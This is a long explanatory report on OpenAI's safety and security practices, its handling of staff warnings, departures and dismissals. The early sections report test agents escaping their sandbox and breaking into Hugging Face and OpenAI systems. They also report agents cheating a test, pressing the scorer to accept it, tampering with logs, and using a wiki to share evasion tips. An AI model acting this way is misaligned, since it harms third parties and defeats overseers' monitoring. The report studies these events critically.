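The two employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. They thought the company could not judge how advanced the models were or make sure they were safe, according to 凤凰网's Chinese summary of the article, *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time, according to the part of the article that Business Standard carried. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures afterwards.

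The newspaper read the messages, so the employees almost certainly gave the warning. The claim that nothing changed depends on the two employees, who spoke anonymously and may not have known about every measure the company took.

Monitoring a test means recording what the model does, checking the records for signs of trouble, and stopping the test if necessary. This takes time, and false alarms can interrupt work for no benefit, so an executive with a release date to meet could reasonably ask whether the delay was worth it. But the employees also said that the tests might fail to show how capable the models were, which was one of the main reasons for running them, and hurrying the tests would not address that concern.

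The two said that, besides their e-mails, staff had raised concerns about testing for months, and that the company had either ignored them or acted too slowly. The Times also saw messages in which employees asked whether the software OpenAI used to manage its everyday security had flaws.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, told the newspaper that the company took every security report seriously and had internal channels for raising concerns. He said it was improving its practices but needed to move faster, and that it had slowed some of its AI development. In the remarks 凤凰网 reported, he did not dispute the contents of the e-mails or of the executives' replies.

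Marcus (2026) concluded in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* that OpenAI should replace its management, which is a lot to conclude from one exchange. Executives at a company of several thousand people receive many warnings, and the public doesn't know how many others they acted on. The two employees had also pointed out a weakness in the tests, which is different from predicting that agents would attack another company.

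### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability. Agents running on two of the models escaped the test environment and reached the internet. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, looking for material that would help them with the tests.

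The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets such as access credentials, according to Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI said the attack did not affect its customers' data.

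In August, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published findings on the agents' behaviour. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary that the agents had found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. This makes the two employees' concern look more serious, because people who monitor a test rely on its logs.

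OpenAI set the limits of this investigation. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the three investigators spent six days at the company. They did not examine the break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Some outside experts said an investigation on these terms could not be truly independent. However, METR thanked OpenAI for later providing a broader set of records, and the investigators said the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they noted.

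The investigation's scope, more than any lack of independence, limits what it can show about whether warnings were ignored. The investigators studied what the agents did and how they reasoned, but did not set out to establish what executives knew or how they had answered their staff.

### The signs OpenAI missed

OpenAI's technical report is more useful here because it describes what the company's staff and monitoring tools noticed before and after the attack.

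| Date in 2026 | What staff or monitoring tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents going online without permission | Training and testing went on |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
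| July 5 | After another alert, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI shut the service down, made fixes and resumed the tests on July 7 |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the tests and, a day later, connected its agents with the Hugging Face attack |

By July 19 the attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days, and Hugging Face had already announced it. OpenAI admitted that, in hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

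On June 27 a monitoring tool raised the alarm, and staff found the cause but let the test continue. Their decision is easier to understand because the agents were taking a hacking test, in which some suspicious activity is normal. The staff on duty made the decision, and nothing in the technical report suggests that an executive overruled them.

The decision to resume on July 7 is harder to defend, because staff now knew that agents had taken control of a service inside the company. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests within two days, and on July 8 agents were on the internet again. The company said that the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet appreciate the message board's existence or importance. An internal team had seen an agent use it in May, but that information had not reached those leaders.

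Unlike the executives in the e-mails, who had received the two employees' warning and decided that speed mattered more, the people responding in July apparently lacked information that colleagues had. A company can have both problems, but better communication would fix only the lack of information.

OpenAI nearly conceded that the two employees had been right about monitoring. It wrote that before the attack, it had monitored models' written reasoning mainly in internal coding work and less in research. It said the system it has since introduced would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim may be optimistic, because OpenAI already understood the incident when it made it. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, which did not happen on June 27.

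It is also uncertain whether the e-mails concerned the tests that went wrong. The executives had talked about releasing models on time, but the model mainly responsible for the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale but played a smaller part. The employees may have been worried about different tests with the same weakness.

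In February 2026, safety experts outside the company publicly raised a related concern, saying OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards that its own policy required for GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models*). These safeguards are meant to catch a model that works against its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that the policy required them only for models that could also work independently over long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it could do. That may have been a fair reading of the policy in February. But by July, OpenAI was testing models that worked on their own for days, so it could no longer justify lacking the safeguards on those grounds.

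### The German wiki and the claim that OpenAI kept it quiet

Since May, another group of OpenAI's agents had been misusing DseWiki, a little-used German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. The agents made more than 15,000 edits and used the site's pages to exchange advice on cheating in tests, getting around OpenAI's restrictions and hiding what they were doing. When a moderator began deleting the pages in June, the agents created backups.

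Independent researchers found the edits in late August, and Reuters reported them on September 4. Two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks and had kept it secret while executives dealt with the consequences of the Hugging Face attack (Seetharaman and Satter, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*).

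*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the Reuters report. The company said the case resembled others it had already disclosed and that the AI industry had no standard for reporting such incidents. It did not say when it had found out. The researchers noticed that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses connected with OpenAI. If they have interpreted this correctly, someone at the company knew about the problem in time to end it, well before the researchers found it.

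The most serious claim is Nolan's, that unnamed employees had told Reuters that executives pressured them to keep quiet. In the Reuters article itself, four people said that some of OpenAI's investigators wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of agent activity, and that others in the company, including legal advisers, resisted. Reuters did not report that executives had told anyone to stay silent.

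The two versions differ significantly. A manager may oppose a wider investigation because the investigators have too much to do, or because it could produce documents that opponents would use in court. Telling employees not to talk about something they have already found is much closer to a cover-up. The Reuters version is safer to rely on because its reporters spoke to the sources.

OpenAI's denial does not settle the matter either. "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false," a spokesperson told Reuters. Willison correctly called this a specific and quite narrow denial. It covers the lawyers but not other executives, and it doesn't address whether officials had kept the incident from the public.

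No American law required OpenAI to disclose the incident, and the company did report it to the European Commission. The Commission confirmed this on September 7 but would not say when it had received the report. EU law requires companies to report serious incidents within 15 days, so the date would show whether OpenAI informed a regulator promptly or only after the story was out. Congressman Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague, Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer.

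OpenAI had made a comparable choice in 2023, when it told its staff but not the public about the break-in to their discussion forum. In that case it could argue that it was the main victim, but the wiki belonged to someone else. Its moderator spent June deleting pages without knowing who was behind them.

### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. He accuses the company of public nuisance and unfair competition, and wants the court to impose civil penalties and order OpenAI to change its practices, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

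California Attorney General Bonta argues in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. He blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court.

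The state has better public evidence that OpenAI missed the warning signs than that it ignored them. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that, in hindsight, some of the signs could have led it to respond earlier, though it did not say that it should have recognised them at the time. To show that OpenAI ignored the signs, the state would need evidence that people with the power to stop the tests understood the danger and went ahead anyway. The two employees' e-mails come closer to this than anything in the technical report, because they show that executives had heard about the poor monitoring beforehand. But the executives could reply that they had expected a badly monitored test to produce unreliable results, not an attack on another company.

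Bonta also says that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is alarming but hard to interpret without a description of the incidents, because opening a forbidden web page and breaking into a company might each count as one loss of control.

*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If so, OpenAI was no more open with the state than it had been with the public about the wiki. However, companies that expect a lawsuit often hand over as little as they can, even when they have nothing unusual to hide.

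According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI responded that the lawsuit seemed to single out one company for a problem that all the major AI laboratories had recognised. 凤凰网 reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked other systems. If companies under different management had similar failures, OpenAI's culture can't be the whole explanation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and longtime critic of the company, told the Times that its safety measures seemed very bad but that other AI companies were not much better.

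But the statement supports the charge that the attack was foreseeable, because if every major laboratory had identified the danger, OpenAI should have known about it too.

### Whether the warnings bear on the recording device

Finding a recorder in a conference room and keeping agents in a test environment off the internet require different defences. Better monitoring of AI models, for example, would not have found the device behind the television. The e-mails can therefore help to explain the bugging case only indirectly, as evidence of how OpenAI's management treated people who warned it about security.

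That connection is reasonable because some of the same people were in charge of both matters. Employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the everyday decisions about security, while Sam Altman was not closely involved. The executives' stated reason, that the company did not want to slow down, was also the one William Saunders and Will DePue gave for weak protection against theft. The two employees also wrote their e-mails before anything had gone wrong, so hindsight can't have influenced them, though it may have influenced what former employees told Reuters in November.

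In July, Hacktron's researchers got into OpenAI's code and warned the company about the protection of its secrets. According to 凤凰网, Stuckey used a Slack channel he shared with the researchers to disparage the lengths they had gone to, and later apologised. Despite his initial irritation, OpenAI had fixed its part of the problem within a day.

The best argument against the inference is that closer monitoring could have delayed a test and in turn a product, while a camera in a conference room would have delayed nothing. Executives who refuse a precaution that slows work may readily agree to one that doesn't, so the answer the two employees received is a poor guide to how the same executives would have treated a request to secure the room. It is a better guide to how they would have treated a proposal to restrict access to the monorepo, which would have slowed engineers down every day.

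There is also no public evidence that anyone warned management about the conference room, so executives may not have had a warning to ignore. The e-mails that reach newspapers are an unrepresentative sample of staff warnings, because employees have little reason to leak a warning that their managers accepted. OpenAI did act on at least one. The day before the Times published its article, the company said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns. By then the Hugging Face attack had made such concerns much harder to dismiss, so the decision is better evidence of how OpenAI treated warnings in September than of how its executives had treated them when they answered the e-mails months earlier.

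The e-mails are good evidence that OpenAI's executives put release dates ahead of a safety warning at least once, and weak evidence about the recorder. The employees' questions about flaws in the company's everyday security software may be more relevant, because that software could have helped protect secrets and premises. But the public record doesn't show what the software did or which flaws the employees meant.

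## Resignations and dismissals over safety and confidentiality

The employees whose e-mails reached The New York Times stayed anonymous. Between February 2024 and October 2026, the press reported on at least fourteen others who either left OpenAI and publicly explained why, or lost their jobs and disputed the reason. Only one of these fourteen, Leopold Aschenbrenner, said a warning about theft led to his departure.

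### Jan Leike's resignation

Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, led the superalignment team, which the company had promised a fifth of its computing power. Sutskever announced on May 14, 2024, that he was leaving, and made no public complaint. Hetzner (2024) reported in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* that Leike followed within hours.

Leike gave his reasons on X a few days later. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, and his team had struggled to get enough computing power for its research. "Safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," he wrote, as quoted by the news site techyes.

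Most coverage focused on that sentence, which is about safety. In another post, Leike listed the subjects he thought deserved much more of OpenAI's attention. The list began with security and also included confidentiality, monitoring, alignment and the effects of AI on society. He evidently saw protecting secrets as a separate problem from safety and thought the company was neglecting both.

Leike mentioned no weakness, theft or ignored warning, so nobody can check what he said about security. He had also led the team on which Aschenbrenner worked until a month earlier, and may have formed his opinion partly from Aschenbrenner's memo, so he is not clearly a second, independent witness.

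Sam Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. The company then broke up the superalignment team and gave its work to other groups. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described this as a familiar cycle that Meta and Google had already gone through. In this cycle, a company sets up a team to study the harm its products might do, loses interest as commercial pressure grows, then dissolves the team and announces that its work is now everybody's responsibility.

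### The agreements that tied shares to silence

In the week Leike resigned, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticise the company. Willison quoted a passage in which Piper wrote that the ban lasted for life and that even admitting it existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, meaning company shares they had already earned.

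Suppose an engineer resigned with $2 million in vested equity and believed that OpenAI protected its models badly. She could stay silent and keep the equity, or speak and risk losing pay for work she had already done. If she signed the exit agreement, she also could not tell a reporter why she wouldn't comment.

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, having lost confidence that OpenAI would build AGI responsibly. He refused to sign the company's exit paperwork. In a statement that thezvi reproduced, he said the paperwork and his exchanges with the company made it clear that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he did not sign. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak was worth more. In 2023 he had told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety". He said Altman appeared to agree but little changed.

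Before the end of May, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so, and it dropped the clause from its standard exit papers. Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's equity. Kokotajlo welcomed the change but was troubled that leaders who had approved the policy claimed not to know about it. Thezvi objected that OpenAI had said only that it did not intend to enforce the old agreements. This is weaker than cancelling them, because a former employee with millions of dollars at stake would have to trust the company not to change its mind.

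Because of these agreements, the lack of public complaints from former staff before May 2024 is almost worthless as evidence that they had none. The agreements also skewed which complaints became public, since people willing to give up a fortune to criticise OpenAI probably held stronger views than the colleagues who signed.

### The Right to Warn letter

OpenAI backed down and lifted its ban on criticism, but former staff still had a duty of confidentiality. A former engineer could now say in an interview that the company's access controls were poor, but he might still break his contract if he described a specific flaw.

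Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies objected to such restrictions in "A Right to Warn", an open letter published on June 4, 2024. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo and William Saunders. The four who still worked there withheld their names. They were a tiny share of OpenAI's staff, but their anonymity suggests that they did not yet trust the company's change of policy.

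The letter asked AI companies for four commitments. They would not forbid criticism about risks or punish it by withholding vested equity. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They would let staff voice such concerns in public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected. If these channels failed, they would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks.

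The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were too weak because they mainly cover illegal acts, while many of the dangers of AI are not yet regulated. The same argument applies to security, because a company can usually protect its own research badly without breaking any law. In the letter, however, the signatories wrote about the dangers of AI and did not complain that OpenAI's secrets were easy to steal.

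Joshua Achiam, who still worked at OpenAI, thought the fourth request was a serious mistake. He wrote that it would let safety staff disclose whatever they judged necessary, and would destroy the trust that had allowed employees of AI laboratories to talk openly about risk for years. He thought they could already speak openly about risk as long as they did not share confidential information. Thezvi doubted that this was the only limit, but agreed that the fourth request was a lot to ask.

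Achiam's objection is especially strong when the danger is theft, because an employee who published the details of an unfixed security flaw would be helping thieves to use it. The letter's signatories partly allowed for this by accepting that staff should use a private channel first once an adequate one existed. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and that rigorous debate was crucial, but it did not say whether it accepted any of the letter's four requests.

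These limits may help explain why public evidence about OpenAI's security is so vague. Saunders told the Senate about vulnerabilities without describing them, and Reuters' sources asked for anonymity two years after OpenAI withdrew the ban on criticism. Saunders and the sources could have had other reasons, such as not wanting to help attackers or annoy a future employer.

### The three dismissals of October 2026

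On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a summary by Sinkewicz (2026), *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", but did not say what the information was or who had received it.

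Balesni and Korbak had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the company's technical contact for METR. They also studied whether people can still follow the reasoning of advanced models. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a monitoring tool can search the text for signs of cheating. Newer designs might do more of that reasoning in a form people cannot read. Wang helped lead a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use.

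On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their side in a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that they had kept to the company's working norms and that their dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to speak. They also posted separate accounts on X.

Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said he received no details and nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a letter, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. He added that OpenAI was still working out its policies during the investigation and that he tried to follow them as they stood. He could still have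 broken a new rule without realising it. If he did, dismissing him without a warning was harsh, but OpenAI's accusation would be true.

Balesni was working with other companies on a joint commitment to keep models' reasoning readable. He said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing anything, checked with his managers, and discussed the work with board members and top executives. Those people could confirm or contradict much of this. They might also say they supported the project without approving each document.

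Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's e-mail. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and she asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it. IT did not, and her mail program mixed the executive's messages with her own. When she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes and again asked IT to remove her access.

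The company's records should show whether she made those requests and how many of the executive's messages she opened. If she is right, OpenAI itself had a lapse in operational security. An intruder who took over her account could also have read the executive's mail, and the company would already have had her requests to close that gap on file.

In the letter, the three also denied a rumour that they had given The Information the material for its September 1 article about OpenAI's Astra model and designs that are harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had also heard a rumour that somebody had shared a board-level memo, but said OpenAI had never asked them about it.

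### OpenAI's case against the three

OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said it had uncovered a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed, according to AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). It also said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas.

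NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused each of the fired employees of more than one violation and said the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company also gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations to let outside auditors work inside the company, keep models' reasoning readable, and set clear rules for how staff may work with outside safety groups.

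In July, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for slowing the development of the most advanced AI, according to the dismissed employees' own letter. This supports OpenAI's denial that it punished people for speaking out, because if it dismissed people simply for voicing such views, it could have dismissed hundreds. The petition is weaker evidence against the narrower charge that OpenAI punished employees for working closely with outsiders, which few did. Dismissing three people can also frighten many who keep their jobs.

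One weakness in OpenAI's account is that its reported explanations differ. Korbak and Balesni both said the company told them the problem was their contact with outside groups, while it told Forlini there was a pattern of misconduct and did not connect the dismissals with METR. Korbak and Balesni may have repeated only the part of the conversation that suited them, or OpenAI may have given them an incomplete explanation. The company has a fair reason not to describe sensitive information to the press, but that reason does not apply to the three people who already knew it. A written list of violations would have given them something definite to answer.

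The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. OpenAI told AFP that it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors. Signed contracts would ease that fear but would not settle why the three lost their jobs.

Congressman Greg Casar wrote that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers". *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a more cautious view from Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI. He said California protects employees who report a problem to the government, to the police or within their own company, but not those who give information to private groups or reporters. Balesni and Korbak may therefore have no claim as whistleblowers even if everything they say is true. They say they were doing their jobs, and have not claimed to be exposing a secret.

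### David Robinson's resignation

Two days after the Journal's report, another safety employee, David Robinson, announced in The Atlantic that he had resigned. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He wanted leading laboratories to work as rigorously as a nuclear power plant, and he blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule.

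A week later, Robinson told NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). OpenAI responded that it was continuing to strengthen its safety and security practices.

That reply does not directly address his complaint, since a company can add controls every month and still be too rushed to use them well. The decision to let the test continue after the June alert may be an example. But no document can confirm or refute a judgement like "broken". Robinson was well placed to see how OpenAI prepared its launches, though he would have learned much less from his reports about who could enter a conference room or copy code.

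### How few departures concerned the protection of secrets

Several other people left over disputes that had little to do with theft. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research, resigned in October 2024 and said it had become hard to publish on subjects he cared about. Fortune's *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (2024) included his resignation in a growing list of departures. A researcher who left in 2025 accused the company of silencing research, which OpenAI denied, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* describes a researcher's resignation over advertising in ChatGPT and the disputed dismissal of a safety executive who had opposed AI-generated erotica, both in early 2026.

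| Stated reason | Who left | The person's account | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of secrets | Aschenbrenner, superalignment researcher, dismissed April 2024 | A memo about foreign espionage cost him his job | He leaked information, and his concerns were not the reason |
| Safety of AI systems | Saunders, alignment researcher, resigned February 2024; Kokotajlo, researcher, resigned April 2024 | They no longer trusted OpenAI to develop AGI responsibly | It was proud of its safety record |
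| Safety of AI systems | Leike, co-head of superalignment, resigned May 2024 | Products came before safety; security also needed more attention | Altman agreed that there was more to do |
| Safety of AI systems | Robinson, head of safety reports, resigned by October 2026 | The culture is "broken" | It keeps strengthening its practices |
| Confidentiality | Balesni and Korbak, safety researchers, dismissed around October 1, 2026 | OpenAI punished them for working with outside groups | They mishandled sensitive information |
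| Confidentiality | Wang, safety programme manager, dismissed around October 1, 2026 | She opened an e-mail by accident | She mishandled sensitive information |
| Confidentiality (limits on publishing) | Brundage, policy researcher, October 2024; a researcher, 2025 | OpenAI restricted what they could publish | It denies suppressing research |
| Other, or none reported | Sutskever, chief scientist, May 2024; a researcher and a safety executive, early 2026; Will DePue, researcher, April 2026 | Advertising, erotica, or no reason given | It dismissed the executive for discriminating against a colleague, which she denies |

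Only Aschenbrenner gave operational security as the main issue in his departure, and OpenAI disputes that it was. Leike included security in a longer list of issues. DePue criticised the company's security, but Reuters did not report that he had resigned over it. OpenAI accused the employees it dismissed in October 2026 of being careless with secrets, whereas Aschenbrenner had accused the company of weak security. At least ten of the fourteen departures were not protests against weak security.

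### Controls that stop spies can also stop warnings

Restricting access to each project, recording who opens which file, and limiting what staff may tell outsiders all help a company catch spies. Former employees had accused OpenAI of doing too little of this. But these measures also make it riskier to pass on a warning, because records that show a thief's downloads also show which researcher sent a worrying result to METR. An engineer who can see only one project is also less likely to notice a danger in another.

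Bloomberg reported that some of the information in the October case concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, according to Nolan. A description of how the company's systems fit together would be valuable to a thief. Sharing it with even an honest recipient adds to the risk, because a small non-profit may be easier to break into than OpenAI. The company had seen earlier in 2026 how a breach at a supplier could endanger its secrets. But outsiders trying to find out how AI agents escaped from a test also need to know how the systems fit together.

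OpenAI staff found the recorder in the executives' conference room at about the time of the dismissals. Nobody has shown a connection, and a thorough investigation of the three would have had to start earlier. Still, the public argued about the dismissals for almost two weeks without knowing that the company had just found evidence of eavesdropping. The discovery makes a stricter attitude to confidential information look less like a pretext, but it does not make the accusations against the three any more likely to be true.

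OpenAI could reduce the conflict with clear written rules on which outside groups staff may speak to, what they may share and who must approve it. Honest researchers would then know the limits, and dishonest ones could not claim to have misunderstood them. The three asked for such rules in their letter. OpenAI says that it agrees with the letter's recommendations and that its policies were already clear. These statements seem hard to reconcile, because clear policies would not need clarifying.

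### Why departures are weak evidence of defects

The fourteen departures in under three years can't show whether most of the staff agreed with the critics. They are a very small share of a staff of several thousand. Reporters seldom interview contented employees who stay, and worried employees who stay have good reason to keep quiet, especially after October 2026.

Even insiders have to guess why their colleagues left. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that he could not speak for everyone who had resigned, but suspected that they shared his view that OpenAI was not ready for AGI. People also leave because they are tired or have better offers, and may mention only their most respectable reason. Senior staff left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in the same week in February 2026, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026), so some of the reasons people leave OpenAI are common to the industry.

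A resignation can still be good evidence of how strongly someone feels, particularly when it costs them money, but it is much weaker evidence that a particular lock, password system or access rule was defective. Hacktron's few days of testing in July are better evidence of such defects than all fourteen departures. OpenAI's own security staff are best placed to judge its defences against theft, and none of the fourteen people who left is known to have been on that staff.

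## Security measures OpenAI took before and after the warnings

OpenAI tightened its security several times before staff found the recorder. But most of the known measures followed an attack, a rival's success or a public dispute, and they mainly protected code, models and networks. Few would have stopped an employee from plugging a small device into a television.

### Altman's search for listening devices

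In *Empire of AI*, a history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao writes that Sam Altman secretly commissioned a countersurveillance audit to search the premises for listening devices that Elon Musk might have left. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, left its board in February 2018. The audit probably took place after that and certainly before the book came out in May 2025, so it came at least sixteen months before staff found the recorder.

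The story suggests that at least Altman took bugging seriously. It is weaker evidence of a lasting precaution, because he was worried about one particular rival. He also kept the search secret, so most staff could not have learned from it what to look out for.

People who search for bugs usually scan for radio signals and then examine sockets, furniture and equipment by hand. A recorder that only saves sound to a memory card emits little that a scanner can detect, so the search by hand matters more. Even a thorough search can find only the devices present that day. If OpenAI had searched the executives' conference room once a month, its chance of finding a device left there for two days would have been about one in fifteen. A quick look behind the television every morning would have worked better and cost almost nothing.

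### The appointments of 2024

On May 28, 2024, two weeks after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announced that they were leaving, OpenAI (2024) said that its board had formed a Safety and Security Committee. The committee had 90 days to make recommendations to the full board. Bret Taylor chaired it and led it with fellow directors Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman.

Altman's seat on the committee was a weakness because an employee who wanted to tell it that management was neglecting security would also have been telling the chief executive. Leopold Aschenbrenner had said he got into trouble for going around his managers. Altman left the committee that September.

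Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined the board and the committee in June. He had led US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency until earlier that year, and OpenAI said he would help protect it from "increasingly sophisticated bad actors", according to Fortune (2024). In its announcement, OpenAI (2024) called him a leading expert in cybersecurity.

Nakasone joined the board three weeks before The New York Times revealed the 2023 intrusion into the staff forum, so OpenAI was not reacting to that article. The directors had known about the intrusion for more than a year, and it may have influenced their decision to appoint him. He would have been unusually well qualified to understand a memo about foreign espionage, but directors do not decide who can access a code repository or whether a meeting room needs a camera.

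Dane Stuckey was much closer to such decisions. He had run security at Palantir, a data company with many military and intelligence customers, and became OpenAI's chief information security officer in October 2024. His appointment shows OpenAI was willing to hire experienced people, though the worst known incidents happened more than a year after he started.

OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (March 2025) reported that the security firm SpecterOps was running continuous simulated attacks on the company's corporate, cloud and production systems. Unlike a policy document, such attacks can show whether a defence works. Sixteen months later, Hacktron got from a public help forum to OpenAI's monorepo in under three days. The login flaw it used may have been new, so SpecterOps may never have had a chance to find it, but the simulated attacks had clearly not led OpenAI to close every route.

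### The tightening of July 2025

On July 8, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had overhauled its security to protect against corporate espionage. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that the changes began in the summer of 2024. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reports that they sped up after January 2025, when the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a rival model. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers so that it imitates the other model. DeepSeek had not commented on the accusation.

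Anyone who can put questions to ChatGPT can collect its answers for distillation without breaking in, so fingerprint readers and offline computers don't prevent it. OpenAI added separate safeguards against it. The episode seems to have alarmed the company about theft in general. A person close to the security team told the newspaper that it "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous".

| Measure | Main threat | Would it have hindered the recorder? |
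|---|---|---|
| Information tenting | Staff learning secrets of projects they do not work on | Slightly, if it had hidden where important meetings took place |
| Fingerprint access | Staff or intruders entering closed areas, perhaps with someone else's badge | Yes, if the conference room had a reader |
| Offline computers | Hackers copying models or research over the internet | No |
| Internet connections denied by default | Malware or staff sending data out | Hardly |
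| Stricter vetting of staff | Hiring someone who intends to steal | Probably not |

**Information tenting** is OpenAI's name for compartmentalisation. McKay reports that while the company was developing o1, a model released in 2024, only people cleared for the project could discuss it in shared parts of the office. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) adds that the practice separated code and data between teams.

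That is hard to reconcile with what Reuters' sources said about code access, unless OpenAI used tents for a few important projects and left most of its code in the monorepo. A person who spoke to the Financial Times described a similarly crude division, in which "you either had everything or nothing". The person said OpenAI got better over time at giving people access to only the projects they needed.

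A recorder gets around tenting by passing what cleared people say to somebody who isn't cleared. Tenting may even make some rooms more attractive to a spy, since it moves sensitive conversations out of shared spaces and behind closed doors. It might have helped earlier, when Abdulrahman Alfozan allegedly asked a staff AI assistant which rooms hosted important meetings, because OpenAI could have limited the assistant's answers to what his work required.

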